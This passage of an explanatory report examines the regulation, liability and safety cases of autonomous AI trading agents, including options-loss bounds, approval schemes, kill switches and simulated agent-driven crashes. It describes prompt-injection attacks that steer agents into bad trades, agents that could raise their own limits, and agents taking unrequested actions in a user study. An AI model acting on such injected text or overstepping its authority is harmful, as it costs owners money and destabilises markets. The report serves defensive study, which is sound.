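By early December 2026, neither the SEC nor the CFTC had adopted a rule specifically for trading agents. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers in October not to wait for guidance, which might be "too limited and too late". In IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, a FINRA executive says that AI does not change firms' duty to supervise.

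The CFTC was closer to writing new rules. In 2024, its staff reminded firms that existing duties applied to AI. In March 2026, it formed a task force covering AI and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Launches Innovation Task Force Focused on Emerging Derivatives Issues* (2026). A panel on October 28 was due to discuss whether and how CFTC rules apply to agents' trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). CFTC chairman Michael Selig has indicated that trading and advice algorithms will need some guardrails, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

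British officials disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in June whether rules that treat all technology alike would remain sufficient, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The law firm Burges Salmon says the Bank has raised the possibility of a framework designed for agents, with kill switches to protect markets. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents reacting to similar information could make markets more volatile, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But that same month Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the committee, did not call for new regulation, and the FCA told Parliament in October that it was not seeking new powers. The FCA does plan to extend its incident reporting rules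 to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500, which would help regulators learn from warnings like the 97 ignored emails as well as from the $460 million loss.

International bodies have mostly issued principles and warnings. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made by AI. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, surveyed the use and risks of AI in a March 2025 report. The Financial Stability Board published a report in October 2025 on how authorities can monitor AI adoption. Neither report is binding. In Australia, the markets regulator named agentic AI as a systemic risk in its 2026 outlook, according to Finder.

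### Who should pay

Proposals for assigning liability differ mainly in whether the user, the developer, the broker or the venue should be responsible.

The current position is close to making the user pay for losses. One argument for this is that the user chooses the goal and the amount at risk, and keeps any profit. If losses were refundable, users could give an agent maximum leverage, keep the gains and claim that every loss was a malfunction. But users are badly placed to find flaws in a model. Suppose a flaw costs each of 10,000 users $200, or $2 million in total, and the developer could find it with $50,000 of testing. No user would sensibly spend more than $200 looking for it, so the flaw may go unfixed if only users are liable.

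That is a good argument for making developers pay for some losses. Foster and Sherman point out that AI companies have largely operated outside securities regulation while enabling important investment decisions. But it is hard to decide which developer is at fault, because one company may supply the model, another the harness, and the user may write the strategy. DXRG's agents favoured some contracts because the prompt listed them, which the company that trained the model could not have controlled.

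Current law on defective products offers limited help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses. US courts also often refuse to let people sue over a defective product if they lost only money. Criminal law is harder still to use against a developer. US prosecutors charged the programmer Jitesh Thakkar with helping a trader spoof by writing software for him. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, and prosecutors dropped the other charges in 2019 after the jury could not agree on them.

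A broker is in the best position to stop an obviously faulty order, because it receives the order and can refuse it. It could reasonably be held liable if it didn't check for duplicate orders or failed to enforce the customer's own limit. Requiring it to judge whether every trade was wise would be much harder to justify, since some customers deliberately choose risky investments. Brokers might also respond by banning agents, and some users would then go back to sharing passwords or move to decentralised exchanges, where they have less protection.

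It would make sense to split responsibility for the runaway agent's purchases by who controlled each fault. The harness developer should answer for failing to record the purchase, the broker for letting through an obvious string of duplicates, and the user for the risk of the first $1,000 purchase. Courts would still have to divide the loss, and they would need complete logs to do it.

Where there is no broker, a regulator could try to control access to money instead. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests registering agents and cutting misbehaving ones off from systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe. Even imperfect enforcement could make harmful activity much harder. This approach could work well for agents that need bank transfers or card payments, but an agent that earns USDC and spends it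 directly on computing would use none of these systems. Regulators would have to reach it through the stablecoin's issuer or the company selling the computing.

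## What a safety case for an unattended trading agent must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It comes before any loss, whereas liability rules determine who pays after an agent has caused one.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example of a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, even if it is updated. Smaller claims support the top one and are themselves supported by evidence. The case also lists "defeaters", which are statements that would undo a claim if true.

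Nobody could establish a claim like that for a trading agent through testing alone. By the 3/*n* rule used for Alpha Arena, a developer would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without a single harmful outcome. Backtests on past prices don't replace these trials. Xia and colleagues found trading costs reported for only 47 of the 80 systems they examined most closely, and only 50 were reported to have been tested on data later than the data used to build them.

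Most of the argument must therefore rest on limits that hold whatever the model writes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is simply safe from claims that it is safe under stated constraints. A trading agent needs the second kind, and the table lists six such claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What code can enforce | What depends on the model |
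|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are bounded | The most that all open positions could lose together | Position sizes, permitted assets, a halt after losses | Whether it makes money within the limits |
| The agent can't widen its own authority | Failed attempts to raise limits with the agent's own tools | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Hostile input can't redirect funds | Attacks on the complete system | A ban on withdrawals, price checks | Whether false news leads to bad trades |
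| It doesn't break market rules | Many runs with a tempting illegal option | Blocks on self-trades and restricted assets | Collusion, use of inside information |
| It can be stopped in time | Timed shutdown drills | A halt that bypasses the model | Very little |
| Harm to others is bounded | Simulations with many agents | Automatic halts, caps on combined positions | How similarly the agents react |

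### What 26 options agents could do

The first claim is harder to support when an agent trades options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer can lose no more than the fee paid for the option, called the premium. The seller keeps the premium but must trade at the fixed price if the buyer chooses to, which can cost the seller far more than the premium. Robinhood limited agents to stocks at first, but in July 2026 it announced that agents could trade options for all its US customers.

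In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) audited language-model agents that trade options. They screened 765 projects on GitHub and found 215 that qualified, more than half of them created in the two weeks around one programming contest. They then scored 26 systems in detail against 18 safeguards. The systems were all eight broker interfaces they found, two academic systems, the seven most popular open-source projects and nine lesser-known ones chosen for variety.

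Each system also received a level from 0 to 4 for its autonomy and another for what it may trade.

| Level | Autonomy | Trading permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives advice only | None |
| 1 | Can only veto a trade | Buy options |
| 2 | A person approves every order | Combine options so that the loss is limited |
| 3 | The agent or a setting can bypass approval | Sell options backed by shares or cash |
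| 4 | No approval step | Sell uncovered options, with nothing behind them |

Of the 26 systems, 17 could trade without a mandatory human step, and 13, including six of the eight broker interfaces, could incur unlimited losses. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model, but only four calculated an order's maximum loss and enforced a limit on it. None of the 26 authenticated the text its agent read or checked market data against a second source.

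Webull's interface contained code to cap the value and quantity of orders, but the software never ran it on options orders. A safety case should therefore include the result of sending a forbidden order, as well as a description of the control meant to reject it.

Wang and Saxena's audit measures what could happen. They found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. They scored the most permissive setup that each system's documents or code allowed, so a customer without permission to sell uncovered options would face less risk. One person scored the first half of the sample, and a language model helped with the rest. No second person scored the systems independently, so the borderline scores are less reliable than the main pattern.

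One of the two best-protected designs was a contest entry with no stars on GitHub. Its ordinary code selects acceptable trades, and the model can only decline them. The design enforces eight of the 18 safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three.

### A bound on the owner's losses

Suppose a trade can never lose more than a fraction *f* of the account's current value, and code halts trading after *n* losing trades. One loss leaves at least 1 − *f* of the account, two leave at least (1 − *f*)², and winning trades in between only add money. The total loss is therefore at most

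1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 5% and *n* at ten, the maximum loss is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. A $10,000 account would keep at least $5,987. An owner who could accept losing at most 20% over ten losing trades would have to keep *f* to about 2.2% or less.

The count must not reset after a win. Otherwise, the agent could lose nine times, gain a few cents and lose nine more times, by which point 60% of the account could be gone. Fees and funding payments must also count towards *f*.

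It is harder to guarantee that no trade can lose more than *f*. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another with a strike price of $95. Each option covers 100 shares, and the agent collects a net $100. The most it can lose is $400, which is 4% of a $10,000 account and within the 5% limit. Without the protective put, it can lose up to $9,900, or 99% of the account, even though it is still betting that the stock won't fall.

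An uncovered call is worse, because a share price has no ceiling. If the agent sells one call with a $100 strike price for $1 a share and the stock jumps to $300, it loses $19,900, almost twice what was in the account. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that had sold uncovered options on natural gas. An 18% jump in the gas price in 2018 wiped out the accounts of about 290 clients, and the fund warned them that they could still owe their broker money. A cap on the number of contracts doesn't prevent this, because a single contract can lose more than the account holds. Four of the 13 systems with unlimited losses had a cap on order size.

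If the agent sends the two puts separately, the sale may go through first and leave the account unprotected. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss of the whole order and of each part, and reject the order if any of these losses exceeds the cap. Taken literally, this rule would also reject the $400 trade, because the put it sells could lose $9,900 by itself. It is more practical to send both puts as a single order, as the contest entry does.

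A price gap can push losses past the bound when *f* depends on a stop loss. Suppose an agent takes a position worth 2.5 times its account and sets a stop 2% below the purchase price, for a planned loss of 5% of the account. If the price falls past the stop and the next buyer offers 10% less than the purchase price, the agent loses 25%. An agent that buys a coin outright with 5% of its money can lose only that 5%, however large the gap. A reliable *f* therefore has to be based on the size and type of the position.

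Opening several positions at once can also lose more than the formula allows. Ten positions opened together, each risking 5% of the same $10,000, could lose $5,000 instead of $4,013. Twenty could lose all $10,000 before the code had counted one losing trade. An operator can prevent this by capping the total that all open positions could lose.

The money can also lose value while the agent does nothing. Airre and Lijour note that USDC temporarily fell to $0.87 in March 2023. A drop like that would undermine any bound stated in dollars.

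Finally, the formula counts only the owner's losses. An agent that profits by manipulating a price or draining a stranger's smart contract therefore never triggers the halt.

### Keeping authority away from the model

The second claim is the easiest to support, because an operator can give the agent a key that can't change settings, as in DX Terminal Pro. Some brokers' designs undermine this claim. For example, the broker tastytrade's interface accepts an agent's order only with a code from a trial run of that order. The agent can request this code itself and use it within 60 seconds, so the step catches careless mistakes but doesn't stop an agent under an attacker's influence. Wang and Saxena want confirmation to go through a channel the agent doesn't control and to apply only to the exact order the person saw.

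Airre and Lijour go further and separate reasoning from spending authority, so the model can only propose a payment. Ordinary code looks up the user's mandate, a verifier checks the invoice or quote, and other code writes the transaction from the verified details. An attacker who took over the model still couldn't choose the recipient. The design suits payments better than trades, because no invoice can show that a purchase of ether was justified. For a trade, the verifier can check little more than the asset, the price and the limits.

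Adding more checks helps less than it might appear. If each of *k* independent checks fails with probability *p*, and a shared fault defeats all of them with probability *q*, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*^*k*)

If five checks each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail together is 1 in 100,000. A 1% chance of a fault shared by all five raises the total to about 1%, and adding a sixth check with the same fault would hardly change it. If one copy of a language model supervises another, the two may share such a fault. The numbers here are illustrative. Airre and Lijour acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their architecture against attackers.

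A safety case also goes out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on evidence that is still valid for the current system and never exceed a ceiling set by its user. If a supplier updated the model behind a trading agent, the agent's limits could shrink automatically until the operator repeated the tests. The same rule could have reduced the authority of Naja and colleagues' agents when a setting switched off their automatic stops.

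### Hostile input and market rules

An attacker can take an agent's money through the market even if withdrawals are banned. Wang and Saxena describe someone who learns an agent's habits in a thinly traded option, publishes text that prompts the agent to buy, and then sells to it at an inflated price. The trade looks ordinary, and the attacker can repeat it. Code can make this less profitable by rejecting orders for thinly traded contracts and orders at prices far from the market.

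An attacker could truthfully tell an agent that protective puts usually expire worthless. If the agent stopped buying them for that reason, it would turn a limited risk into a very large one. A filter for lies or hidden instructions may not catch this message. Checking the order's maximum loss works better here because it doesn't depend on how the agent reached its decision.

How often attacks succeed depends on the model's behavior, and current evidence doesn't support treating the risk as negligible. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 study also by Wang and Saxena, cites tests in which instructions hidden in outside text succeeded in 11% to 30% of cases against three leading models from early 2026. Newer models may resist better, but even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

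Replaying famous attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In the study, researchers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a 2013 post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, which falsely reported explosions at the White House. With the original wording, the model sold in 28% of its decisions and recognised the hoax in most of the others. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. A developer should therefore test an agent with attacks that can't have been in its training data.

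Code can support part of the claim about market rules. It can block an agent from trading with itself, and an agent with no access to its owner's email can't trade on a merger mentioned there. Code can't easily recognise collusion between two agents that never communicate, so a developer also needs the propensity tests described earlier, repeated many times with different wording. If those tests don't exist, the developer should state in the safety case that this part of the claim has no support yet. The RobotCorp example is similarly limited to the claim that a case for deployment could be made once the planned controls and evidence are in place.

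### Could the owner approve every trade?

Per-trade approval may be practical even for an agent that runs all day. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents made about 300,000 trades over 21 days, or roughly four per agent per day. An owner who spent a minute on each trade would need about four minutes a day.

Trading rates vary widely around the average. At the highest activity setting, the rate works out at 48 to 60 trades a day, many of which would come while the owner was asleep. If prices move independently from hour to hour, the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50% imply moves of about 6% to 29% over an eight-hour night. An approval would therefore need a price limit and an expiry time.

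People also approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
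|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 |
| A model decides which actions to show | 54% | 10 |
| Users set rules in advance | 40% | 11 |

Asking people to approve each action worked best, but they still accepted 40% of the unrequested actions. Standing rules did worst, mainly because users chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Whenever someone chose "never", the software blocked the action without needing anyone's attention.

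The session took about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about months of use. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do.

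Customers can find it hard to judge the risk of a trade they are asked to approve. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require customers to approve every order from an agent, yet Wang and Saxena rate the worst loss at both as unlimited. If the agent leaves out a protective option, the customer sees a routine order that pays them a premium. The broker should calculate the maximum loss and show it on the approval screen.

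It should also show how the order adds to earlier ones, since ten purchases of the same token may look harmless one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined effect.

### Limits, delays, exceptions and kill switches

Per-trade approval makes most sense for an owner who trades a few times a day and understands the orders. The alternatives suit different dangers.

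| Control | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in code | Orders whose maximum loss is easy to calculate | Harmful orders that stay within the limits |
| Delays | Withdrawals, new recipients, higher limits | Trades that have to happen quickly |
| Exception-based review | Rare orders with large or irreversible effects | Habitual approval, or a rule that misses the danger |
| Kill switch | Faults that continue over many orders | A large loss from a single order |

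Delays work poorly for trades but very well for changes to an agent's authority. An owner rarely needs to double an agent's limit within seconds. A one-day wait, with a notice sent to the owner's phone, would give them time to cancel a change made by an intruder.

In exception-based review, a person checks only the orders that need human attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which code rejects forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For a trading agent, code could reject uncovered options, approve small purchases of major coins, and ask a person about everything else.

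An unanswered approval request should count as a refusal. In Yan's study, a model screened 18 scripted actions and flagged ten, including all seven that the user had not requested. People then approved those seven 46% of the time. Refusing everything flagged would have blocked all seven, along with three of the 11 actions the user wanted. That may be too strict for a travel assistant, but it suits a trading agent, because a missed purchase usually costs much less than an uncovered option can. The study used only one fixed set of screening decisions, so other screening models may do worse.

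A kill switch needs automatic triggers for fast faults, because a person may take too long to respond. The runaway agent in the previous section placed $20,000 of orders a minute. If its owner had taken five minutes to respond to an alert, it would have placed another $100,000 of orders. A manual switch serves as a backup.

### Stopping many agents without causing a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* looked for such triggers in 15 published designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and one popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision. Seven of the designs had released code, but none of it enforced a stop loss or position limit outside the model. One release lacked both the risk agent and the stop loss described in its paper. These are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, and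 anyone who connected one to a real account would have to add these protections themselves.

The study then simulated a market to measure the harm from the missing controls. Three models decided whether to sell 300 shares in various situations, and simulated agents copied their decisions. The asset was always worth $100, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below that. The table shows the average maximum fall below $100 with 400 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

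| | Fake headline | Large sale by another trader | Crash started by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Ten-minute halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position cap, and a halt after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News needs a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

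With all three controls, the agents no longer deepened any of the falls. Checking the news helped only against the fake headline, because in the other two cases the agents were reacting to prices. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, and the recent average price that determines the pause fell along with the market.

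The halts worked because the agents stopped trading and kept their shares. When the researchers replaced the halts with stop losses that sold at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales set off more stops. Barton and colleagues' calculation favoured selling at a stop, but it covered individual positions and didn't model thousands of agents selling at once.

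The simulation favours holding, because its price always recovers to $100. The researchers also tested an 8% fall in the asset's true value. Without controls, the investors still ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held, because their agents sold near the bottom. That supports the halts, though a real stock can keep falling for months after bad news.

Halting an agent without closing its positions is safe only if those positions are safe to leave open. A halted agent with 20 times leverage would soon face liquidation, and one that had sold an uncovered call could keep losing money without limit. The first claim therefore supports the fifth, because an operator who limits what each position can lose can stop the agent at any moment without having to close its positions.

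The sharp-fall halt also produced false alarms in a calm market, stopping the DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times an hour and agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Combined with the loss limits, it still kept the falls close to their level without agents.

The sixth claim is the hardest for a single developer to support, because the danger depends on how many similar agents other people run. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026. To cause a crash, those 1,500 agents would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way, and giving agents different schedules made a crash less likely. A developer can't check any of this from one account. Brokers and exchanges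 can see the combined positions, so they would have to supply that evidence and enforce the limits on those positions.
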